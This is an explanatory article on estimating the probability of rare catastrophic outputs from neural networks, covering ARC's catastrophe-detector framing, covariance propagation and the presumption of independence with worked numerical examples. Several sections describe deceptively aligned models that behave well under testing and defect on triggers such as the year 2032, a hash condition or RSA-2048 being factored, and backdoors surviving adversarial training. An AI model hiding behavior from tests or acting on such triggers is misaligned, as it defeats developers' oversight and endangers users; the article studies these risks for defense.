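# Estimating the probability of catastrophic AI behavior with a detector model and modeled activations

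## Why rare catastrophes escape testing

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how likely a machine learning model is to produce a specified kind of output when that output is too rare to appear in random testing. AI safety researchers care about it because some outputs could do so much damage that even a tiny chance of one matters. They call the probability of such a rare and very harmful output tail risk. The usual way to measure how often a model produces an output is to run it many times and count. This works very well for common faults, but it gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in the number of runs. Since 2024, researchers have published a small body of work on estimating these probabilities from the calculations inside the model instead.

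### Networks and input distributions

The models are neural networks, which carry out a long calculation in layers. The input, such as a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. It then passes the resulting list to the next layer. The weights are set during training and stay fixed afterward. The numbers at each layer, called activations, depend on the input. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The simplest way to run the model is to output the token with the highest score.

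Nothing in this calculation is random once the input is fixed, so a probability has to come from the inputs. An input distribution (D) assigns a probability to each possible input. For example, an input might be a page drawn at random from a collection of web pages, or ten tokens, each drawn independently from a list. The probability of a bad output under D is the total probability of all the inputs that lead to one. Chatbots usually add some randomness as they write, but this changes little because the random bits can be counted as part of the input, as Hilton (2025) remarked to a questioner in *Low probability estimation*. Drawing inputs from D also makes the activations vary, so every layer has its own distribution.

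Any realistic model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to sample. Even the small language models that Parulekar and Liu (2026) used in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ different ten-token inputs.

### What a billion samples can show

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from D, runs the model on each and counts the bad outputs. If the probability of a bad output is p, the tester should expect np of them. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small.

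Suppose a test draws n = 10⁹ random samples, each with probability p of catastrophic behavior. If p is 10⁻¹⁰, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1, and about nine in ten such tests will find none. If p is 10⁻²⁰, the expected number is 10⁻¹¹, and practically every test will find none. Finding none therefore barely helps a tester distinguish the two values, because it is only about 1.1 times as likely under the smaller as under the larger, although they differ by a factor of ten billion. Random sampling is little help in estimating probabilities far below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines how to estimate probabilities too small for sampling to measure.

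If a billion samples contain no bad output, the test rules out, at the usual 95% level, any probability above roughly three in a billion (3/n for n samples), but it can't rule out lower ones. If the true probability p is 10⁻¹⁰, about one test of this size in ten finds a bad output, and its estimate is then at least 10⁻⁹, ten times too high. The typical relative error of the count is about 1/√(np), so an estimate good to within 10% needs about 100/p samples, or a trillion when p is 10⁻¹⁰. Parulekar and Liu met this problem in their reference values, which came from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs of each small model. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ should occur about four times in that many runs, which leaves a relative standard error of about 48%.

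The difference between two such small probabilities matters when a system handles a billion requests a day. At 10⁻¹⁰ per request, the system would produce a catastrophe about every ten days, and at 10⁻²⁰, about once in 270 million years. The billion-sample test would most likely have found no catastrophes in either case. This comparison favors the tester because it assumes that the requests people actually send resemble draws from D.

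### The engineering assistant

The standard illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which set out the research programme in September 2024. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. In the example, the target model (M) is a powerful AI engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. The developers want useful suggestions, but they never want the assistant to suggest an action that results in large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

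ARC uses "catastrophic" only for behavior that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not qualify. ARC supposes that the developers have a catastrophe detector, an automatic check that can tell whether a suggested action would do large-scale harm, but that running it on every suggestion after release would cost too much. The developers can therefore use the detector only in training and testing, and they need assurance about the assistant before people start to rely on it.

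Today, the developers would most likely use adversarial training. A red team, made up of people or other AI systems assigned to attack the model, searches for project descriptions that lead to a catastrophic suggestion. The developers train the assistant until those descriptions no longer have that effect, and then the red team searches for more. The weakness of this procedure is that it trains the assistant only on inputs that somebody has found.

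ARC describes three ways in which catastrophic inputs can get past red-teaming. Ordinary users may, in their own projects, happen to enter inputs that the red team didn't consider. Other users will search for such inputs and may put more resources into the search than the red team did. ARC points out that people often "jailbreak" AI systems (get them to break their developers' rules) soon after release. Finally, an intelligent model may deliberately avoid catastrophic actions whenever it suspects that it is in training. A bigger red-team budget would help somewhat with the first two problems, but it may not help at all with a model that can recognize a test.

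Some evidence supports this worry. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for researchers seeking grants for technical AI safety work, describes adversarial training of language models as generalizing poorly and degrading their general abilities. It also cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues on backdoors, which are bad behaviors that researchers plant in a model and tie to a particular trigger. Adversarial training failed to remove the backdoors and in some cases made them worse. This finding should carry limited weight, because the guide lists whether it replicates as a question worth funding. A model with a planted backdoor is also only a stand-in for one that came to hide its behavior through ordinary training.

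### Deceptive alignment and distribution shift

ARC calls a model "deceptively aligned" if it has harmful aims and pretends to be benign so that it can cause harm later. A deceptively aligned engineering assistant would avoid building doomsday devices throughout training and look for a chance to build one when the harm would be real.

Hilton, who works at ARC, gives an example that is easier to reason about, in which a model checks with every input whether the year is 2032 yet. The model behaves exactly as its developers want unless the answer is yes, in which case it does something completely different. A red team that doesn't know about the check has no special reason to try 2032. A red team that does know still has to produce documents that pass for 2032, and changing the dates on old newspaper articles probably won't work, since an intelligent model can spot the inconsistencies. A trigger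 based on a cryptographic hash function would be even harder to test. Such a function turns any input into a string of digits, and is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. If the trigger were an input whose hash is a long string of zeros, a red team could know the trigger exactly and still have no practical way to find such an input.

The 2032 model also shows why a probability near zero can be worth estimating. The bad behavior is extremely unlikely on today's documents but almost certain on the documents the model will meet in 2032, even if its weights stay the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those the model meets in use. It doesn't require a scheming model. Parulekar and Liu also mention attackers who cause the shift with jailbreaks, and models that learned a goal that fit the training data but differs from the intended goal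 on other inputs. Wu and Hilton give distribution shift as their reason for studying such small probabilities. They are interested in a model's worst-case behavior, and a shift can make that behavior much more common than it was in testing.

Testing can fail even without distribution shift. In a footnote, ARC observes that an AI system typically spends far more time in use than in training. It could act catastrophically at a constant low rate, on inputs that look just like the training inputs, and still probably get through training unnoticed. If the rate were one in a hundred million, a million test runs would have a 99% chance of missing the behavior, while a billion uses would produce about ten catastrophes.

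The methods above are black-box methods, which learn about a model by finding inputs and looking at the outputs, while white-box methods also use the model's internals. In the 2032 example, Hilton hopes an analyst could see the branch in the model's computation and then remove it, without ever producing a convincing document from the future. In its theory post, ARC has the related but weaker goal of estimating the probability that the detector fires on an input from D. ARC expects even a rough estimate to help distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one, because the deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real situation.

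### Where the research came from

Mark Xu wrote the theory post, which describes joint research with seven other people. Wu and Hilton reported the first experiments in an October 2024 paper, which the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* introduces as the group's first empirical paper. They compare two families of methods on small language models. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to sampled activations or output scores and estimates the rare event's probability from the distribution's tail.

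The next year, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (Open Philanthropy, 2025) offered funding to outside researchers. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, with applications due by April 15, 2025. It starred its favorite areas, including "white-box estimation of rare misbehavior". Much like ARC, it reasoned that the worst behavior may appear only in situations that are rare before release, hard to find by searching over inputs, and common afterwards. It grouped the topic with theoretical work under the heading "Trust from first principles". It argued that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories of how they work, and it wanted something similar for AI.

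In the accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy asked for follow-up work to Wu and Hilton's paper, including new methods for its benchmarks. It preferred projects in settings where brute-force sampling is still feasible, so that researchers could check low-compute estimates against the true frequency. It was most excited about better activation extrapolation, especially with help from interpretability research (the study of what the activations inside a network represent). It was also interested, "to a lesser degree", in better importance sampling.

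That ranking went against the results so far, since Hilton still reported in 2025 that black-box methods were in the lead. The funder's reason was that activation extrapolation may keep working on behaviors that are too rare, or have preconditions too complicated, for importance sampling to find. This is plausible, but the desired brute-force checks can't fully test it, because brute force can only measure events that enough sampling would find. A method that passes these checks at probabilities of one in a billion would still have to be taken partly on trust at 10⁻²⁰.

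ARC has since turned to simpler networks, which are easier to analyze mathematically. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of networks with random weights without running any samples through them. (The Wu of the 2024 paper is Gabriel Wu.) They describe low probability estimation as closely related to their motivation for the work.

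Parulekar and Liu, at Johns Hopkins University, thank Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for partly funding their July 2026 paper. They do not name a grant programme, so it is unclear whether the money came from the 2025 call, though the paper would have suited that call. They used Wu and Hilton's benchmark and started from multilevel splitting, a sampling technique the guide had suggested, but ran it on activations instead of text.

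## Letting a detector define the catastrophe

The developers of the engineering assistant want to know how likely it is to suggest something disastrous. "Disastrous" isn't a mathematical property, so nobody can calculate its probability from a network's weights. The Alignment Research Center gets around this by letting the catastrophe detector (C) supply the definition. Whatever the detector flags counts as a catastrophe, and the quantity to estimate is

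p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

Here x is a single input, such as one project description, and M(x) is the action that the target model suggests. C returns 1 if it flags that action as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. If D gave equal weight to a trillion inputs and C flagged the suggested action for three of them, p would be 3 × 10⁻¹².

### Joining the two networks

If C is also a neural network, its first layer can take as input the list of numbers that M's last layer produces. A 40-layer M followed by a 20-layer C makes a 60-layer network that takes in a project description and outputs a 0 or a 1. ARC writes this composed network as C ∘ M.

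Joining M and C lets an estimator treat what M will do and whether that would be harmful as a single problem. A method that follows a distribution through the layers of a network can start from D and continue through M and C to the final 0 or 1.

ARC notes in a footnote that C may need the input x as well as the output, because an instruction to open a valve fully could be harmless in one plant and lethal in another. ARC leaves x out of C only to keep the notation short. Including x is easy in theory, since M can output a copy of it along with its answer, though it may be harder in practice. Wu and colleagues can treat a simple formula applied to a network's output as one more activation function, but they warn that formulas that also depend on the input may take more work.

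C has to be a network only for the joining step, not for the definition of p. In its summary of the 2024 experiments, the Alignment Research Center allows C to be any yes-or-no property of the output that a computer can calculate.

### Harm, detected harm and the estimate

It is easy to run together three different numbers. One is the probability h that M, given an input from D, produces an output that would really cause a catastrophe. Another is p, the probability that C fires. The third is the estimator's guess at p. If C catches a fraction d of the real catastrophes and raises a false alarm on a fraction f of the harmless outputs, then

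p = dh + f(1 − h).

Suppose h is 10⁻⁸, and C catches one catastrophe in a hundred and falsely flags one harmless output in a billion. Then p is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, about a ninth of h, and ten of every eleven alarms are false. An estimator that returned 10⁻¹² would be too low by a further factor of about 1,100.

The two errors need different remedies. More computation can reduce the estimator's error, and researchers can measure that error by sampling where p is large enough. More sampling with C only gives a more exact value of p, so it can't show how far p is from h. To learn d and f, somebody has to judge the outputs by some means other than C.

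For the sake of the example, ARC assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that developers can find a useful assistant that never triggers it. ARC doesn't yet know how to build such a detector. Its default candidate, a weaker but trusted model that inspects the stronger model's suggestions, could fail to satisfy both assumptions. Hilton likewise said in his 2025 talk that a full solution to the formal problem would still leave open how to define the catastrophe.

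### What the definition buys

ARC earlier worked on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), whose target is much vaguer. In its standard example, an AI system called SmartVault learns to act so that a diamond appears to stay in a room. If somebody tampers with the sensors, a thief can remove the diamond while the readings still look normal. The owner wants to know whether the diamond is really there, but "diamond" is an informal concept, and nobody has a formula that picks it out from the sensor readings or the weights. This makes it hard even to say what would count as solving the problem.

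By contrast, p is a definite number once researchers have chosen M, C and D, even if nobody can compute it. Two methods that give different answers can't both be right, and in small cases brute force can show which is closer. ARC gives these "relatively objective success criteria" as one of its reasons for choosing the problem.

The informal part of the question is still there, but it is now inside C. ARC thinks the trade could help even with the vault. Nobody can write a perfect test for tampering, but a skilled thief might still trip an imperfect one once in a trillion attempts. Developers could then estimate the probability of detected tampering and train the vault to reduce it, without any examples of sophisticated tampering. In the notation above, d would be 10⁻¹². False alarms would have to be even rarer, or they would obscure the real detections.

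Estimating p before release also makes it possible to use a detector that is too expensive to run afterward, like the engineering assistant's. ARC adds that filtering every output can itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback action. For example, if a filter blocks a flight controller's command halfway through a landing, the aircraft is still in the air and may have no safe alternative.

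### Twenty directions at once

ARC uses a made-up detector to show how anyone could estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. This detector converts the suggested action into a point in an internal space, and fires only if the point lies too far out in 20 specific directions at the same time. For each direction, an analyst looks for a feature of M, meaning some pattern in its activations, that pushes the point that way. Suppose each feature is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

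(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

At a billion runs per second, a tester would wait about 3 × 10²³ years for the first example. The analyst only needs enough samples to measure 20 fairly common events, and to know that C fires when they all occur together. Hilton describes the 2032 model similarly. One neuron might check the president's name while two others check other details, and an algorithm could detect that all three together would trigger the bad behavior without identifying what would activate any of them.

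Multiplying the frequencies assumes that the features are independent. If the 20 features are always active together, the probability is 10⁻², 38 orders of magnitude higher than the product. If two of them are never active together, it is zero. The individual frequencies are compatible with every value in between, so on their own they only bound the probability at one in a hundred or less.

A very weak link between the features can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that one input in a million activates all 20 features, and that on the other inputs they are independent as before. The true probability is now about 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴⁰. Each feature is still active on almost exactly one input in a hundred, and any two of them are active together about 101 times in a million inputs instead of 100. A tester who compared the features in pairs would almost certainly miss the difference.

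Deceptive alignment could produce this pattern, since a single decision to cause harm might push the output in all 20 directions. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post objected that presuming independence underestimates risk when the events behind a catastrophe are correlated, and gave the example of a model that plans to turn on its developers once somebody factors RSA-2048, a number far too large to factor today. ARC presumes independence only until an analyst finds a reason to drop it, and its stated goal is to find such reasons in the network's structure. An analyst may be able to do that if the link is in M's weights.

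The link may come from the prompts rather than the weights, though. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* directs readers to a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. Matolcsi imagines an AI system that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and supposes that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 samples. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three together would be 8 × 10⁻¹². But in the prompts people write, these properties may well go together or exclude each other, so an analyst could understand M and C completely and still get the probability badly wrong.

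### Stand-ins for a real detector

Nobody has a detector for doomsday devices, so ARC's experiments use much simpler events instead. Wu and Hilton define the catastrophe as a language model giving its highest score to one chosen token, and Hilton's example is "tree". C then only compares the final scores, which takes hardly any computation. Wu and Hilton admit that this is unrealistic, because a developer worried about a single token could easily filter it out. The event is rare, as a catastrophe would be, but it isn't hard to recognize.

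Wu and colleagues replace the last activation function in a random network with a threshold that returns 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the network's average output is a probability. Hilton also describes a one-layer network with Gaussian inputs, where the event is that all the output neurons are on at once. This example is the closest to the 20 directions. If the inputs are centered on zero, each neuron is on half the time, so 30 independent neurons would all be on with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. The actual probability depends on how the weights correlate the neurons.

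Wu and Hilton proposed a far more realistic detector but didn't test it. To define the event "M writes buggy code", they would pass M's code to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and ask it to think step by step about whether the code contains bugs. C would return 1 if the reply ended in "YES". This example shows that a formal definition can cover something people care about. It also shows how h differs from p, because GPT-4 will miss some bugs and report others that don't exist. To be a single function, C would have to use one frozen version of GPT-4 with a fixed rule for choosing tokens.

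### Systems that reason in steps or use tools

The GPT-4 detector can't be described as one network stacked on another, because it writes its reasoning token by token, and each token it chooses becomes part of the input to the next run of the network. Many target models work this way too. Wu and Hilton say that the behaviors people really worry about probably involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world.

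The definition of p still works in most of these cases. A system that writes a thousand tokens is a thousand copies of the same network in a row, with a token-choosing step after each. Random choices can go into x as extra random bits. If the system runs Python code, the interpreter also follows definite rules, so C(M(x)) is still 0 or 1 for every x. But it is doubtful whether anyone can estimate p for such a chain.

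A reader commenting on ARC's post asked whether catastrophe detectors would be large neural networks. ARC hopes to let its weaker, trusted model think for longer, question the stronger model, and use separate experiments, none of which is possible in a single pass through a network. But if ARC settled for a single pass, the detector might need little enough compute to run on every output in deployment, and the reader thought such monitoring would already solve most of the problem.

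Xu replied that practical detectors would consist of neural networks interacting with things like Python and the scientific literature. He thought that a network reasoning in text could do everything on ARC's list except the experiments, though he made no claim about how well. He also answered that monitoring doesn't give developers a model they believe is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that they may have no safe fallback when the monitor fires. The reader accepted the point about fallbacks. That point is a good reason to want an estimate of p even when C takes little compute to run, but it doesn't make p easier to estimate when C is a long chain of reasoning.

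The reader's technical worry was the step that picks the highest-scoring token. The usual activation functions respond to a small change in input with a small change in output, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can switch which one is picked and alter everything the model writes afterward. The reader also doubted that modeling activations could ever show that a detector's reasoning always ends in "no catastrophe", since a useful detector will raise suspicions and then dismiss most of them. Xu thought this difficulty was "probably not that bad", because estimating a probability through a single pass is already so hard that any method able to do it would have to handle abstract concepts.

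Depth adds to the problem, because the approximation can drift at every layer, and a 100-layer detector that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning applies a million layers in a row. When a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post raised this, the reply was that a model's own reasoning stays coherent as it gets longer, so something must be stabilizing it, and an estimator would have to capture that effect. The estimator would probably have to model high-level properties of the distribution instead of the activations themselves. No one has yet demonstrated such a method on a reasoning model.

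Xu expected that a method that worked in the worst case for neural networks would extend easily to more general systems. He didn't expect this of methods that work only in typical cases, although he thought they could still improve safety. The results so far are for typical cases. For instance, the guarantees of Wu and colleagues hold on average over random weights. By Xu's distinction, such results give little reason to expect success with a detector that reasons and runs code.

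Matolcsi is more pessimistic. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and trying to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in a threat to kill the user. C is trivial here, since it only has to read the last few words. The difficulty is all in M, which could produce such an ending in countless unlikely ways, and he thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible. If ChatGPT can search the web, the probability also depends on what is on the internet.

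When a questioner raised complex, interactive threats in 2025, Hilton agreed that a practical method must handle repeated generation, random sampling and calls to Python, and he called this "scarily ambitious". He wants a method that can handle any formal system. A Python interpreter is a formal system but the internet isn't, so if a model searches the web, p has no definite value until D includes a distribution over the search results. Xu suggested using the model's own predictions of what a tool will return, or learning regularities in the tool's behavior. Matolcsi considers learning such regularities an unsolved problem.

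## Passing a distribution through the network layer by layer

When a composed network runs once from input to verdict, with no tools and no written reasoning, p depends only on the weights and on D. The Alignment Research Center proposed estimating p from the weights and D alone, by approximating how activations are distributed at each layer when the inputs come from D. This method, called layer-by-layer activation modeling, doesn't need any examples of catastrophic inputs.

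### The general procedure

The composed network is a chain of n functions f₀, f₁, …, fₙ₋₁, one for each layer. An input x₀ becomes x₁ = f₀(x₀), then x₂ = f₁(x₁), and so on up to xₙ, which is C's output of 0 or 1. If x₀ is drawn from D, every later xᵢ has an exact distribution, but it is usually far too complicated to write down, so ARC replaces it with an approximation, Pᵢ.

An analyst has to supply a family of distributions for each layer, simple enough to store and calculate with, and an update rule that takes the approximation for one layer and picks a member of the next layer's family. The calculation starts with P₀ = D, or with an approximation of D if D isn't in the first layer's family, and applies the rule n times. The estimate of p is the probability that Pₙ gives to the outcome 1.

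Suppose D gives equal weight to a million known project descriptions, and the families allow any distribution over finitely many points. P₀ is then a list of a million inputs. The update rule applies f₀ to every item on the list, which gives the exact distribution of x₁, and later layers work the same way. The last list contains a million zeros and ones, and the share of ones is exactly p. In this case the procedure just runs the network on every input.

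It therefore has the same weakness as red-teaming, since a list with no catastrophic input gives an estimate of zero. A more useful family has to assign some probability to inputs that aren't on the list, but then the update rule is no longer exact.

### Matching means and covariances

ARC's simplest example of such a family is the multivariate Gaussians, which extend the bell curve to many numbers at once. A Gaussian's mean vector μ lists the average of each activation. The diagonal entries of its covariance matrix Σ are the activations' variances, and each other entry measures how strongly two activations vary together. μ and Σ determine the whole distribution, including its tails.

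Even if the activations at one layer follow a Gaussian exactly, those at the next usually don't. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, bends the bell curve out of shape. The update rule has to pick the Gaussian that comes closest, and ARC measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If r is the true distribution and q the approximation, this is

KL(r‖q) = the average of log r(x) − log q(x), with x drawn from r.

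The divergence is zero if r and q are the same, and positive otherwise. It is large when q gives low probability to values that are likely under r.

Among all Gaussians, the one with the same mean and covariance as r minimizes this divergence. The proof is short for a single activation. Let r have mean m and variance v, and let q be a Gaussian with mean a and variance s. Only the −log q(x) part depends on q, and its average is

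½ log(2πs) + (v + (m − a)²)/(2s).

For any s, this is smallest when a = m. Its derivative with respect to s is then 1/(2s) − v/(2s²), which is zero when s = v. The same argument works for vectors, and statisticians call the resulting rule moment matching. (Strictly, a ReLU's output has a lump of probability at exactly zero, which makes its divergence from every Gaussian infinite. Moment matching still minimizes the part that depends on the Gaussian.)

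The next step is to calculate the mean and covariance of the layer's output. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, so if the input has mean μ and covariance Σ, the output has mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. Both formulas are exact, whatever the shape of the distribution.

For a ReLU, the formulas assume that the input is Gaussian. If it has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output has mean

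m = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

and variance

(μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ) − m².

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1) falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (Frey and Hinton, 1998) used these formulas to train networks to extract visual features in two tasks, one with images of bars and one on stereo disparity (the shift between the views from two eyes).

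The covariance between two ReLU outputs is harder to calculate. Some later methods tracked only the variances and ignored the rest of the matrix, while others approximated the covariances. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, found an exact formula that works for ReLU and several other activation functions. If two Gaussian inputs have correlation ρ, the covariance of the outputs is an infinite series in powers of ρ, whose coefficients depend on how the mean output changes as the mean input changes. For two standard normal inputs to ReLUs, the series begins

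ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

With ρ = 0.5, these three terms give a covariance of 0.145. Each output has variance 0.341, so the correlation between the outputs is about 0.43, slightly below the inputs' 0.5.

Researchers call the whole calculation covariance propagation. For a layer with n activations, the step WΣWᵀ takes about 2n³ multiplications, compared with n² for running one input through the layer. With 10,000 activations per layer, covariance propagation would take about as much computation as 20,000 ordinary runs, far less than a test with a billion samples. Wright and colleagues' formula covers only activation functions that act on each number separately. Language models also contain steps that combine several numbers nonlinearly, which need further approximations.

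ARC suggests using the Gaussian estimate for a broader kind of adversarial training. A red team would choose the μ₀ and Σ₀ of an input distribution to make the estimated probability of catastrophe as high as possible, and the developers would then train M to lower that estimate. This would train M against a whole region of inputs at once, including inputs nobody has seen. But training could also lower the estimate without making catastrophe less likely, by changing the activations in ways the Gaussian doesn't capture.

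### Two ReLUs and a threshold

The estimate can be far off even for a very small network. One example takes two independent standard normal inputs, X and Y, passes each through a ReLU, and adds the results. The detector fires if the sum is above 5.

The formulas give each ReLU output a mean of φ(0) = 0.399. Its average square is 0.5, because the ReLU keeps half of the distribution, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The sum therefore has mean 0.798, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. The threshold is (5 − 0.798)/0.826 = 5.09 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian exceeds this threshold with a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, or once in 5.6 million inputs.

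The true probability is easy to calculate directly. When X and Y are both positive, the ReLUs change nothing and the sum is X + Y. The sum of two independent standard normals is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation √2, so 5 is only 3.54 standard deviations above the mean, and X + Y exceeds 5 with probability 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. Accounting for the cases in which one input is negative changes this by only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The detector therefore fires about once in 4,900 inputs, so the Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of about 1,100.

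The mean and variance in this estimate were exactly right, so the error comes from using them to predict the tail. A ReLU turns negative inputs into zeros, which cuts the variance from 1 to 0.341, but it leaves large positive inputs unchanged. The upper tail of the sum therefore falls off as slowly as it would without the ReLUs, while the matched Gaussian falls off faster because of its smaller variance. Tail probabilities shrink roughly like e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations, so the difference between 3.54 and 5.09 is enough to produce the factor of 1,100.

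The error depends very strongly on how rare the event is:

| Detector fires above | True probability | Matched Gaussian | Underestimated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 × 10⁻² | 7.3 × 10⁻² | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 |
| 8 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5.7 billion |

Somebody who checked the method only at the threshold of 2, where sampling is easy, would think it worked fairly well.

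The Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 gives almost exactly the right probability above 5, which the matched Gaussian does not. But it also puts half of its probability on negative sums, which never occur, so its KL divergence is 0.37 higher than the matched Gaussian's. Getting the tail above 5 right improves the divergence by less than 0.002, so minimizing the divergence still selects the matched Gaussian.

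In a deeper network, the means are wrong too. Another ReLU leaves the sum unchanged because it is never negative, so its mean stays at 0.798. But the matched Gaussian has about 17% of its probability below zero. The ReLU formula moves that 17% to zero and gives a mean of 0.871, which is 9% too high.

Two ReLUs are a hard case for a Gaussian approximation. Each neuron in a real layer adds up many activations, and by the central limit theorem, a sum of many weakly related quantities tends toward a Gaussian. Wright and colleagues mention this as a loose justification for their Gaussian assumption. Wide layers do improve the approximation, but the theorem mostly describes the middle of the distribution. If the network adds up 100 ReLU outputs instead of two, and the detector again fires at 5.09 standard deviations above the mean, the true probability is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is still about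 13 times the Gaussian estimate.

The approximation is avoidable in principle. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, point out that a ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs where the same ReLUs are on. If the inputs are Gaussian, the outputs are therefore a mixture of truncated Gaussians, which are cut off at the region boundaries. The direct calculation above used this fact, with one region for each combination of signs of X and Y.

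Two ReLUs have four on-off patterns, but 300 ReLUs could have as many as 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Chaudhari and Moura therefore propose an algorithm that finds the most probable patterns. This is a sensible way to describe a network's usual behavior, but a catastrophe could easily depend on a pattern too improbable for the algorithm to find.

### The presumption of independence

Covariance propagation tracks only means and covariances, so it has to assume something about the rest of the distribution. ARC justifies its assumption with its earlier work on reasoning that falls short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts with an analyst who has estimates for the averages of two quantities, X and Y, but no information about how they are related. The analyst's best guess for the average of XY is then the product of the two averages. For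 events, this means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. Analysts revise the guess if they find a connection between X and Y.

Their main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. However, a prime above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other connections lower that chance, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved the corrected estimate, but most mathematicians would be very surprised if it were wrong.

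The same rule can also fail completely. It again predicts infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 in which both numbers are prime, but one of the two is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that such an estimate does not account for connections nobody has noticed yet. An estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ for the probability of a catastrophe would have the same limitation.

Another of their examples resembles the problem of estimating rare catastrophes. SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function with 256 output bits, and they ask how likely it is that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros. They go through the calculation step by step, treating the inputs to each operation as independent, and find that practically every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each input then has a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, of producing all zeros. Since there are 2²⁵⁶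 possible inputs, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. If a model's bad behavior depended on such a hash, the figure for a single input would be a reasonable estimate of the probability of that behavior on a random input, and calculating it wouldn't require finding the trigger.

The three authors also apply the rule to arithmetic circuits, which are calculations built from additions and multiplications. Their simplest version, mean propagation, tracks only the average of each intermediate value and treats the values as independent. This gives poor results even for a single multiplication. If z is a standard normal variable, mean propagation estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1. Covariance propagation corrects this by also tracking how each pair of values is related. ARC's Gaussian method is the same algorithm applied to a neural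 network.

Covariances still don't determine how three or more values behave together, so the algorithm treats the values as jointly Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues choose a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that it adds the least further structure. They also see no general reason to expect deviations from a Gaussian to push an estimate up rather than down. That may be fair when the analyst knows nothing more about the circuit. For a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, though, the direction is predictable, because the ReLUs cut off the lower tail and leave the upper one.

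In the ReLU example, the covariance between X and Y strongly affects the probability that the detector fires. If Y is a copy of X, the detector fires whenever X is above 2.5, which has a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻³. If Y is always −X, one ReLU is off whenever the other is on, and the probability falls to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The mean of the sum is 0.798 in both cases, as it was with independent inputs, so mean propagation gives the same result for all three. Covariance propagation ranks the three cases correctly, but its estimates are 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the copy and 1.6 × 10⁻¹² for the negative, which are too low by factors of about 40 and 360,000.

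Christiano and colleagues found covariance propagation much more reasonable than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks. They could not turn this into a formal guarantee, and they note that it is easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than making no estimate at all. Researchers can extend the calculation to further statistics, which capture some of the distribution's shape that the covariance misses.

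### Independent linear features

A Gaussian is also a poor model of an activation that is usually near zero and occasionally very large. Suppose an activation equals 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. Under a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability of reaching 10 is about 10⁻²³, while the true probability is 10⁻². Interpretability researchers think that much of what a language model represents is roughly on-off in this way.

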